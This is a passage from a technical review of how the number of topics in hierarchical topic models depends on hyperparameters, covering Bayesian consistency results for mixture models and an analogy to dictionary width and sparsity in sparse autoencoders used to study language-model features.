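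On artificial collections of 400 documents with eight topics, the method's estimates were close to the hyperparameter values used to generate the text. It estimated η and α as 0.24 and 0.24 when both were 0.25, and as 4.9 and 4.2 when both were 4.

George and Doss also applied the method to nine small collections of newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles, and measured how well the chosen settings predicted unseen documents. On eight of the nine, the chosen settings beat three default choices from the literature and popular software. For 29 articles about wild cats, setting both η and α to 0.1 instead made each word of an unseen article roughly 5 per cent less probable on average. Over an article of about 440 words, that compounds to a factor of about seven billion.

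The learned settings also depend on the method used to learn them. On six artificial collections, George and Doss compared their method with two faster ones in common use. One, a variational method, gave estimates that were far from the maximum and depended strongly on the starting values. The other, based on Gibbs sampling, came much closer, but its estimates still fell outside the 95 per cent confidence region for the maximum. So when an analyst reports a value of η that the software "learned" from the data, another program might not reproduce it.

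They also advise against learning a separate weight for every topic when there are many, because a collection contains too little information to estimate so many weights accurately. Wallach and colleagues, however, recommend learning them. The two recommendations are compatible if the aims differ, since weights that describe the collection inaccurately can still improve prediction and stability.

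All these experiments fixed the number of topics, usually at the known number of categories. The marginal likelihood can then determine η quite sharply. For two sets of newsgroup posts, with six and five topics, Xia and Doss plot its peak between η = 0.17 and η = 0.20. With sixty topics, each topic would have been narrower and the best η would probably have been smaller. The text can therefore determine η for a given number of topics, but an hLDA analyst needs to find η and the number of topics together.

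George and Doss tried to extend the method to the hierarchical Dirichlet process, a flat model with no fixed number of topics, but could not find the formula they needed for the ratio of priors. This ratio may be easier to find for hLDA, since the seating formula gives the prior probability of any finite tree. The greater obstacle is that the method needs a sampler that moves freely through the posterior, and the standard sampler for hLDA does not.

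### How far results shift between plausible settings

If the settings can't be determined with confidence, an analyst can at least report how much the conclusions change across the plausible ones. This takes little computation, because the analyst can also use the ratios that George and Doss use for the marginal likelihood to reweight samples from one run for many settings.

They demonstrated this on 23 Wikipedia articles about three groups of wild cats, with three topics and 220 combinations of η between 0.6 and 1.1 and α between 0.15 and 1.1. For each combination they estimated the probability that two particular articles have nearly the same mixture of topics, and the expected distance between two of the topics. Both varied considerably, by more than sampling error could explain given the confidence bands around the estimates. The range of η was less than twofold, compared with the thousandfold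 range that Koltcov and colleagues tested on trees.

The collection is tiny, and George and Doss chose it because its topics are hard to tell apart, so larger collections may well be less sensitive. But nodes deep in a topic tree often have about as few documents, and neighbouring nodes often have similar vocabularies, so a sensitivity analysis like this would be especially valuable there.

### Criteria from outside the model

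Analysts can also choose settings by how well the finished model performs some task. They most often use held-out likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to documents it has not seen. This criterion is sensible for prediction, but it tends to favour more topics than people would want to read. In the patent experiment, the best-performing prior had a held-out log-probability per word of −6.15 with 25 topics, −6.13 with 50, −6.11 with 75 and −6.10 with 100. The score was still improving at 100 topics, which is about one for every ten abstracts, in a collection devoted to a single technology. Going from 25 to 100 topics raised the probability per word by only about 5 per cent.

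Blei and colleagues used held-out likelihood to compare hLDA with LDA on the computer science abstracts. hLDA predicted better than LDA at every number of topics they tried near the hLDA result. They expected LDA to overtake it with enough topics, because documents in LDA can combine topics freely. So the comparison supports using a tree when the number of topics is limited, but it doesn't confirm that 140 is the right number. The likelihood estimates are also less reliable than they look, because they were computed with the harmonic mean method, which Xia and Doss criticise for converging very slowly.

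Koltcov and colleagues proposed a criterion that does not reward prediction. For a level with T topics and a vocabulary of W words, they count a word as prominent in a topic if its probability there is above 1/W. Let ρ be the average share of the vocabulary that is prominent in a topic, and P the average total probability of a topic's prominent words. The Rényi entropy of the level is

[−log ρ − (log P)/T] × T/(T − 1),

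and they look for the number of topics that makes it smallest. They interpret the minimum as the point where the model contains the most information.

The formula makes the entropy fall as topics are added, even if the topics stay equally concentrated. If 5 per cent of the vocabulary is prominent in every topic and accounts for 90 per cent of each topic's probability, the entropy is 6.1 for two topics, 3.3 for ten and 3.0 for a hundred. A minimum appears only when topics in larger models have fewer prominent words, which raises −log ρ. The location of the minimum therefore depends on both the text and the form of the penalty.

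The criterion worked best for hierarchical additive regularisation, in which the analyst sets the number of topics on each level and the program adds penalty terms to the usual measure of fit. On a collection with 7 broad and 33 narrow labels, the entropy was lowest at 10 topics on one level and 36 to 42 on the next, which are 43 per cent and 9 to 27 per cent above the respective numbers of labels. For hierarchical Pachinko allocation, which links topics in a network of fixed size rather than a growing tree, the criterion could identify only one level.

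For hLDA, where the criterion failed, the analyst can only change η or another setting and see how many topics result, rather than fitting each number of topics in turn and comparing the entropies, as the other two models allow.

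## Would more data reveal the true number of topics?

Held-out likelihood, marginal likelihood and entropy all work on a corpus of fixed size. In many statistical problems, a simpler remedy is to collect more data until the evidence outweighs any reasonable prior. For example, two people with different initial beliefs about the share of red balls in an urn will agree after enough draws. If the number of topics behaved like that share, a poor choice of γ or η would matter only in small corpora.

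Suppose the data come from K₀ groups, and let K_n be the number of groups the model finds among n items. The posterior is consistent for the number of groups if the probability that K_n = K₀, given the data, tends to 1 as n grows.

The main theorems concern Dirichlet process mixtures, which are flat models that group items by the CRP and give each group its own distribution from a chosen family, such as bell curves with different centres. Such a model has infinitely many of these distributions, called components, but n items can occupy only finitely many. Analysts therefore use the number of occupied components, K_n, to estimate how many components generated the data.

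### One bell curve, several groups

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) studies perhaps the easiest possible case. The data are independent draws from one bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's components are bell curves with variance 1, the prior on their centres is the same curve that generated the data, and γ = 1. The right answer is one group, and the model's family includes the true component. Yet the paper proves that the posterior probability of one group tends to 0 as the number of draws grows, and the proof extends to any fixed γ.

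The seating formula shows how this can happen. It gives a single group of n items a prior probability proportional to γ(n − 1)!. If one particular item moves to a group of its own, that becomes γ²(n − 2)!, which is smaller by a factor of

γ/(n − 1).

With 10,000 items and γ = 1, a split that moves one particular item into its own group is about 10,000 times less probable under the prior than keeping all the items in a single group. But there are 10,000 such splits, one for each item, so their combined prior odds are γn/(n − 1), or almost exactly γ. Adding data barely changes these odds, because the number of possible splits grows at the same rate as each one becomes less probable.

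The data could still rule the splits out, so the likelihood matters too. For large n, an item with value x is exp(x²/4)/√2 times as probable in its own group as in the large one. This factor is 0.7 at x = 0, 1.9 at x = 2 and 6.7 at x = 3, and its average over standard normal data is exactly 1. The total odds of splitting off a single item, relative to keeping one group, therefore stay near γ. At γ = 1, these splits are together about as probable as the one true group, so the posterior probability of that group cannot settle above one half.

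Larger splits finish the argument. The same count for groups of k items gives total odds of about γ/k, as long as k is small compared with n. The odds of two groups against one are thus at least about

γ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

with more terms as n grows. This sum has no upper limit, so the probability of one group goes to 0.

But it goes there very slowly. At γ = 1, splits of up to 100 items give odds of about 5 to 1 against the single group. At γ = 0.01, the sum in brackets has to reach 100 before two groups are as probable as one, which on this rough count takes about 10⁴³ items. That is far more than any real dataset contains, so an inconsistent model can still give the right answer in practice.

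### The general theorem

In a longer companion paper, Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extended the result to many other families of components. Their theorem has two conditions for a given number of groups, t:

- The prior penalty for moving one item into its own group grows no faster than n.
- However one divides the data into t groups, at least a fixed fraction f of the items can each leave for a group of their own without making the data less probable by more than a fixed factor c.

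Under these conditions, the posterior probability of t groups does not tend to 1. For the CRP, the proof bounds it above by C/(1 + C) in large samples, where C = t(t + 1)c/(γf). This bound can be high. With t = 3, c = 2, f = 1/2 and γ = 1, C is 48 and the bound is 98 per cent. The general theorem is therefore weaker than the result for the single bell curve, where the probability of the correct number of groups falls to 0.

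The conditions hold for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, several other continuous families, and essentially all discrete families, including the multinomial, which describes the word counts of a document whose words all come from one topic.

Miller and Harrison think the extra groups come mainly from the prior's distribution of group sizes, rather than from its expected number of groups, which grows with log n. Even when we fix the number of groups, the CRP favours divisions in which at least one group is tiny. In their simulations with four true components, the model produced four large groups and often a few very small extra ones.

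Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, extended the theorem to Gibbs-type processes. This class includes the CRP and the Pitman–Yor process, a CRP variant whose second parameter, σ, makes new groups more common. They also proved inconsistency for several versions with a fixed maximum of K components whenever the true number is below K, so truncation alone does not solve the problem.

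They illustrated this with data from three well-separated bell curves and a model limited to ten components. The table gives the posterior mean number of groups.

| Items | Concentration 0.1 | Concentration 10 | Concentration 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.07 | 8.1 | 9.99 |
| 20,000 | 3.01 | 8.7 | about 10 |

With a concentration of 10 or 30, a thousand times more data moves the estimated number of topics away from the true number, three, and towards the limit of ten. With a concentration of 0.1, the estimate is correct from 200 items onwards, although the theorem applies there too. Throughout this range, the concentration affects the estimate more than the amount of data does.

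### Three ways to restore consistency

*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that giving γ a prior instead of fixing it can make the inferred number of groups converge to the true number in cases where every fixed γ fails. The posterior mean of γ then replaces the fixed value in the odds of an extra group. While the number of groups stays the same, this mean shrinks roughly as 1/log n, where n is the number of items. With an exponential prior of mean 1 and a single group, direct calculation gives a posterior mean of about 0.095 for 10,000 items and 0.066 for a million.

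The theorem covers a narrow class of data. Every component must have the same shape, shifted along a line, and must be zero outside a bounded interval. The true components must not overlap at all. The prior on γ must also keep large values improbable. For one uniform component, the proof works with a gamma prior whose rate is at least 38, which for an exponential prior means an average γ of at most 0.026. (Priors with an upper limit, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 5, avoid this restriction.)

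For bell-curve components, Ascolani and colleagues proved consistency only when all the data points are identical. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary bell-curve data may be harder. The total odds of the small splits counted earlier grow like γ log n, so if γ shrinks only like 1/log n, the odds of an extra group may not fall to zero. Although unproven, this possibility is a reason not to assume that the theorem extends to every model with a learned γ.

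Where the remedy does work, the posterior for γ converges to 0. Learning γ then turns off the part of the prior that produces new groups, rather than uncovering a natural rate at which they appear.

Another approach, the mixture of finite mixtures, assumes a finite rather than infinite number of components. The analyst puts a prior directly on that number, and the model then draws the components' weights. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior concentrates on the true number if the component family is right and different mixtures always give different distributions.

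Single-item splits become rare here as the number of items grows. With two components and a uniform prior on their weights, every division of n items, from 0 and n to n and 0, is equally probable, so the chance that exactly one item is separated from the rest is 2/(n + 1), or about 1 in 5,000 for 10,000 items. Under the CRP, the corresponding total odds stay near γ.

The last approach keeps the Dirichlet process and adjusts its output afterwards. *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019) introduced the merge-truncate-merge algorithm. It merges components that lie close together, then cuts off those with very little weight and merges them into the rest. The resulting number of components is a consistent estimate of the true number, provided that the analyst knows how fast the fitted mixture approaches the true mixture.

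Alamichel and colleagues extended this guarantee to some Pitman–Yor and truncated mixtures. But the algorithm's constant c sets how much it removes, and they found no explicit guideline for choosing c. In their simulations with three true components, some value of c gave the right number of groups at every sample size, smaller values left extra groups, and values that were too large removed every group. They suggest trying a range of values and looking for a plateau in the number of groups. This is sensible, but the analyst again has a setting that controls the number of groups.

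### How large is the excess in practice?

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how much the theorems matter at ordinary sample sizes. They generated 50 datasets of 500 points and 50 of 10,000 points from four overlapping two-dimensional bell curves, the smallest with 1 per cent of the points. They then fitted Dirichlet process mixtures and mixtures of finite mixtures, using the correct component family for both.

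With 500 points, the models gave fairly similar results. With 10,000, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to find too many groups, and in some datasets its most probable number was above four. Chaumeny and colleagues had the model learn its concentration under an exponential prior with mean 1, but this did not remove the excess at 10,000 points. The excess was limited, however, and consisted of small groups.

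People who use these models usually collect thousands of groupings from a sampler and publish one representative rather than the whole posterior. When Chaumeny and colleagues chose the representative by variation of information, the distance Wallach and colleagues used to compare topic assignments, they got four groups in all 50 of the large datasets. The small extra groups differ from one sample to the next, so they tend to disappear in the summary. Another common method gave 161 groups on one of the same datasets. The choice of summary can change the number of groups far more than the inconsistency does.

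### When the components have the wrong shape

All these remedies assume that the analyst has chosen the right family of components. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that mixtures of finite mixtures also fail without that assumption. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture from the model's family, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components tends to 0 as the data grow. The theorem also requires the family to meet some regularity conditions, which bell curves with unknown means and variances satisfy.

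The proof first shows that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. It then shows that, for any number k, every mixture of k components stays at least some minimum distance from the true distribution. Enough data will therefore rule out any given number of components, however large.

More data makes this problem worse, because the effect of even a tiny misfit grows with the number of items. If an extra component makes each item 0.1 per cent more probable on average, it multiplies the probability of the data by 2.7 over 1,000 items, which a prior can easily outweigh, but by about 10⁴³ over 100,000 items.

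Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of bell curves to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two bell curves, the posterior concentrated on the right number. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails, the inferred number kept rising as the samples grew. It also rose when only 1 per cent of the points came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two bell curves.

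The same happened with gene activity measurements from mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the posterior included the number of cell types that biologists had identified, but with larger samples it moved to higher numbers. The posterior can look narrow at any one sample size, so an analyst who fits the model only once won't see that the estimate rises with more data. If the analyst sets an upper limit on the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that limit.

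Chaumeny and colleagues compared the two sources of error on 3,005 cells from the same study, which distinguished seven cell types. They used ten genes and two families of bell curves. One family allowed correlations between genes, and the other, which is popular because it is faster, did not. With correlations, the most probable number of groups was eight for both kinds of mixture. Without them, it was 16 for the mixture of finite mixtures and 18 for the Dirichlet process mixture. Changing the family of components thus added 8 to 10 groups, compared with at most two from changing the prior on groupings.

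Summaries did not correct this error. Even those based on variation of information gave 14 to 19 groups for the simpler family. But the extra groups mostly subdivided those the more flexible family had found, so a biologist could still interpret them.

### From flat groups to topic trees

The theorems above are about flat clustering, in which each item belongs to exactly one group. The case closest to text is a model of equal-length documents with one topic each. None of the theorems covers hLDA or the hierarchical Dirichlet process, where a document has several topics. We have to check which parts of each argument also apply to trees.

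The counting argument also applies to the prior on trees. In a tree with L levels, a document can leave its path at any of the L − 1 steps down and start a new branch there. If every leaf holds many documents, direct calculation from the nCRP gives total prior odds of about (L − 1)γ per leaf for splitting off one document. For a three-level tree with 25 leaves and γ = 1, the total odds are about 50 to 1 in favour of some split, before taking the documents' words into account.

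A document's words are usually far less probable under a new topic than under an established topic that fits them. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and an established topic spreads nearly all its probability evenly over 100 of them. A typical 100-token document from that topic would be about 10⁹³ times less probable under a new topic at η = 0.01, and about 10⁸⁹ times less probable at η = 1. If we average over every document the established topic could generate, the ratio of the document's probability under the new topic to its probability under the established one is still 1, as it was for the bell curve. But that average depends on documents that will never turn up in a real collection, such as a page that repeats one word 100 times.

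So for long documents with a single topic, the inconsistency theorem is true but has almost no practical effect. It matters more at a level that receives only one or two of a document's tokens, where the new topic is only about 10 or 100 times less probable. In hLDA, a document that starts a new branch can also move some of its words up to topics it still shares with others, which makes the new branch less improbable. Small splits are therefore most likely to survive near the bottom of a tree.

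Misspecification is probably the greater problem for text. hLDA treats words within a topic as independent draws, but an article that uses "enzyme" once is likely to use it again. Extra topics can account for some of this repetition. If they made each word only 0.1 per cent more probable, the likelihood of the 68,000 words in the computer science abstracts would rise by a factor of about 10²⁹. Longer documents make accidental splits less likely, but they also provide more evidence that the model describes topics wrongly.

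The theorem of Cai and colleagues does not apply directly to documents of one fixed length, though. It requires a true distribution that finite mixtures can approach but never equal. Documents of a fixed length can have only finitely many combinations of word counts, so every mixture of topics, even an infinite one, is identical to some finite mixture. But that finite mixture may need so many topics that the fitted number would keep rising at every corpus size an analyst could reach.

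A more basic difficulty is that consistency is defined relative to a true number of topics, and real text has no agreed true tree. People dispute even the labels of 20 Newsgroups. Simulations have a known true tree, but the ones described earlier used small collections, so they can't show whether the inferred number would stay right as the collection grew.

### A number that ought to grow

Miller and Harrison consider it a misapplication of Dirichlet process mixtures, which have infinitely many components, to use them to count the components of a finite mixture. They do not regard their result as a defect of the models. If the process behind the data has infinitely many components, it makes sense to ask how many have appeared so far, and the model's posterior addresses that question.

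This defence is stronger for text than for many other kinds of data. A species of antelope may have two subspecies no matter how many animals a biologist samples, but a journal that publishes another 10,000 papers will probably cover new subjects. It would be hard to justify a model whose expected number of topics was the same for 500 abstracts as for 5 million. Under this view, the fitted number describes a corpus of a particular size, and the field itself has no finite number of topics.

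The analyst still has to choose how fast the number of topics should grow. When a collection goes from 10,000 documents to a million, the expected number of groups rises by a factor of about 1.5 under a CRP with γ = 1. It rises roughly tenfold under a Pitman–Yor process with σ = 0.5, because the number of groups grows in proportion to n^σ for n documents.

An analyst could check how the number of topics grows by fitting the same model, with the same settings, to nested samples of a corpus, as Cai and colleagues did with cells. A rising number would not by itself support the defence, since misspecification also makes it rise, so the analyst would have to read the new topics. If they cover material missing from the smaller samples, the larger samples probably contain more subjects. If they split old topics into near-copies, they are more likely compensating for a poor fit.

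## Does dictionary width play the same role in sparse autoencoders?

When a topic model finds more topics in a larger corpus, someone has to read them to learn whether they cover new subjects or split old ones. Leask and colleagues devised a similar but automated test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to look for a language model's features. Features are properties of a text that the model represents internally, such as its language or subject. Researchers have to fix the dictionary width without knowing how many features there are. This would matter little if a wider dictionary only added features that a narrower one had missed, because they could keep widening it until nothing new appeared.

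### What an SAE computes

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers at every layer. Researchers call this list an activation, and in GPT-2 small it has 768 entries. An SAE processes an activation, x, in two steps. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. That gives one number, f_i, for each latent i, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

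x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M,

where M is the dictionary width, d_i is the direction of latent i (another list of 768 numbers) and b is a constant list. The directions make up the dictionary.

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants to make the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ lowers L0, the average number of active latents, but makes the reconstruction worse. This version is a ReLU SAE, named after the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each activation, so the researcher sets L0 directly.

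The objective penalizes active latents but not dictionary size, M. A wider SAE could copy a narrower one and leave its other latents unused, so the lowest achievable value of the objective never rises with M. The objective therefore can't be used to tell whether a dictionary is too wide.

Shi and colleagues point out that training SAEs of several widths also does not measure how many features the model represents in its 768 dimensions.

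Earlier researchers conjectured that a wide enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Their eight SAEs for GPT-2 small started at 768 latents and doubled in width each time. They trained all eight on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. Reconstruction error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 to 2.22 at the first and from 1.21 to 1.14 at the last. L0 was 35 for the narrowest SAE and between 39 and 44 for the others. Like the held-out likelihood of the patent abstracts, reconstruction error was still improving at the largest size they tried.

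Leask and colleagues investigated what the extra latents do by adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a procedure they call stitching. They call an added latent novel if it lowers the reconstruction error, because it carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks. They call it a reconstruction latent if it raises the error, because the narrower dictionary already had that information and the stitched SAE now counts it twice.

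Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7. Of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 are novel relative to the 768-latent SAE, and the other 879 are reconstruction latents. Adding all the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent.

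One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrower dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error rises by 0.59 when the phrase appears, while the wider SAE's rises by 0.29. So the narrower dictionary is incomplete, and the extra latents add features it lacks as well as refining those it has.

For reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues replaced the similar latents in the narrower SAE with the wider SAE's versions. By alternating additions and swaps, they turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one, and continued up to 12,288. Additions raised L0, while swaps lowered it on average because the wider SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. They report in the main text that both steps improved reconstruction on average, but in an appendix that swaps generally made it worse.

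They repeated the test on two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and again found both kinds of latent. For these SAEs, they lowered the threshold to 0.4 after an exploratory analysis. The number of "new" latents therefore depends on a cutoff chosen outside the SAE, much as the number of topics depends on how large a topic must be to count.

### Latents made of other latents

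Some latents in the wider dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every combination, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give "blue square" and each of the other combinations its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they add no information. (A topic tree has a similar difficulty: if it branches by colour first, it needs a separate node for squares under each colour.)

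To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their wide SAEs. It rebuilt each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore seem to combine parts that a narrow dictionary already has.

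But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so latents in wide SAEs may contain much besides these combinations. The meta-SAE also had its own width and L0, and other values might have divided the Einstein latent differently. To check the descriptions of the meta-latents, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini match them to the right latent out of five. It succeeded for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but not that the language model uses these parts.

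Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several widths for the task at hand. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and their methods do not identify which width a task needs.

### How a general latent loses its cases

The sparsity penalty can also distort latents when one feature is a special case of another. In an invented example, a text has 100 words that begin with S, and 25 of them are the word "short". The model has one direction for "begins with S" and another, perpendicular and equally strong, for "is the word *short*". An SAE learns different latents depending on how many it has for these words.

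With a single latent, no constants and no sparsity penalty, the error is smallest when the latent's direction mixes the two features, with 0.30 units of "short" for each unit of "begins with S". The latent then adds a little of "short" to all the other S-words. Researchers use the term hedging for this merging of features that tend to occur together when a dictionary is too narrow.

With two latents, the SAE could represent both features correctly. The 75 other S-words would activate one latent each and the 25 occurrences of "short" would activate two, for a total penalty of 125 (in units of λ). But if the second latent's direction is the sum of the two features and the first latent is off for "short", the penalty falls to 100, because every word activates only one latent. The reconstruction is still perfect. If every direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the penalty is about 110,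 which is still below 125.

This outcome is called absorption, and the calculation follows a derivation by Chanin and colleagues, as presented by Shi and colleagues. The general latent does not activate on "short", although the word begins with S. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the latent most strongly would see only S-words and could easily think it detects every S-word.

With many more latents, the general latent can disappear, leaving separate ones for "short", "small", "said" and so on. This is called feature splitting, although the model's features themselves don't change.

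Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no missed words and no false alarms, but it did not activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. Switching off this second latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the second latent's direction that signals an initial S. This is strong evidence of absorption, but it covers only one latent in one dictionary.

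Karvonen and colleagues provide broader evidence with SAEBench, a benchmark for which they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Shi and colleagues report that widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for six of the seven. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first part of the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which favours general features in the early latents. SAEBench measures absorption by comparison with classifiers trained on labelled words, because nobody has a list of the model's own features.

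A wider dictionary can score better on the SAE's own objective even when there are no more features to find. Makelov and colleagues sampled points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two, a result Shi and colleagues also describe. This held for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7, and more data would not change it. Two directions can represent the centres of the clouds but not the scatter of points around them, and the extra latents reduce the error from that scatter. Mixtures of bell curves gained components for a similar reason when the data came from distributions with heavier tails.

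### The number of active latents matters too

The choice of L0 can distort features even when the width is right. In the S-word example, suppose only one latent may be active per word. Two latents that match the features exactly can't rebuild "short", because it needs both. The absorbing pair can, so a limit that is too low favors the wrong latents.

Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 produces mixtures of features that tend to occur together, while too high an L0 allows other mixtures that reconstruct the activation without matching its features. In synthetic data with known features, Chanin found that latents had the most accurate directions at one L0 but were active on the right inputs at another, so there may be no single correct L0.

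The correct width does not guarantee the correct features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Two designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. Even at the correct width, recovery depended heavily on the training method. Shi and colleagues report that, in the same kind of test, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions and a Matryoshka SAE only 0.03 per cent.

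### Three widths and three levels of sparsity

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied width and L0 separately on real activations. They trained seven kinds of SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents, and the target L0 was 32, 64 or 128. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which set the SAE's starting values and the order of the text.

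They measured reconstruction by R², the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. To measure agreement between seeds, they matched the latents in one run one-to-one with those in another and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. A dead latent is active on fewer than one token in a million. Duplicates are latents in a group whose directions are all very similar, and the published number is an average over four similarity thresholds. The table gives the results for the two designs described earlier. The TopK SAEs had essentially no dead latents at any setting.

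| Width | Target L0 | TopK: R² | TopK: agreement | TopK: duplicates | ReLU: R² | ReLU: agreement | ReLU: duplicates | ReLU: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 247 | 1 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 136 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 45 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 51 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 640 | 1 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 375 | 0 |
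| 6,144 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 172 | 0 |
| 12,288 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 121 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1,369 | 709 |
| 12,288 | 64 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1,040 | 0 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 490 | 0 |

For TopK, quadrupling the width raises R² by 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers agreement by 0.06 to 0.09. Quadrupling L0 raises R² by 0.04 or 0.05 and lowers agreement by 0.14 to 0.17, so within this range L0 has about twice the effect of width, or more, on both measures.

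The TopK SAE with the best reconstruction also has the lowest agreement between runs, at 0.61. Many latents in one run have no close counterpart in the next, so a researcher who chose the settings by R² would get the least reproducible dictionary.

The ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds than the TopK SAEs, but this advantage is partly an artefact. Duplicates make close matches easier to find, and they account for 11 per cent of the dictionary at the largest width and lowest L0. Choi and colleagues also chose the ReLU settings partly by how well the resulting SAEs scored on agreement, whereas for TopK they set k to the target L0.

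A wider dictionary does not necessarily have more latents in use. In the same experiment on GPT-2 small, a ReLU SAE with an L0 near 32 had 12,288 latents, and about 7,200 of them were dead. Removing duplicates as well leaves about 4,700, compared with about 4,900 in the SAE with half the width.

Choi and colleagues propose ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best latent values for each activation. On Pythia-160M, its agreement was 0.88 at the smallest width and lowest L0 and 0.81 at the largest width and highest L0, with almost no duplicates. Its agreement was much steadier than TopK's, although it still fell as the dictionary widened. Training at the largest width took about ten times as long per token, and the experiments cover only small models.

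Leask and colleagues had found more agreement between SAEs of the same width, where 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. But they allowed several latents to share one counterpart, while Choi and colleagues required one-to-one matches, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Width as a form of truncation

The comparison between these settings and those of a topic tree is an analogy that Leask and colleagues do not make. Width is closer to the truncation of a topic tree than to the concentration parameter γ. Both width and γ affect how many parts the model has, but γ makes each new branch more or less probable without ever ruling one out. An SAE with 12,288 latents can't have another one, and its objective doesn't penalize having the first 12,288.

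Truncation does little harm when the limit is high and the model leaves some of its capacity unused, as happened with Paisley and colleagues' Wikipedia tree. The TopK SAEs in the table, however, used essentially their whole dictionary at every width. An extra term in their training objective makes this more likely, because it trains inactive latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error, which tends to bring them back into use. So the number of latents in use mostly reflects the limit the researcher set.

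Dead latents don't reliably show that the limit is high enough either, because their number can change while the model and its features stay the same. On Pythia-160M, the widest ReLU SAE had 709 dead latents at an L0 near 32 and none at 64, while TopK had none at either L0.

Cai and colleagues found that mixture models whose components have the wrong shape typically use as many components as the analyst allows. SAE latents may also have the wrong shape for some features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Each latent is a single direction, so an SAE may cover a circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc. A wider dictionary can divide the circle more finely. Counting those latents would greatly overstate the number of features.

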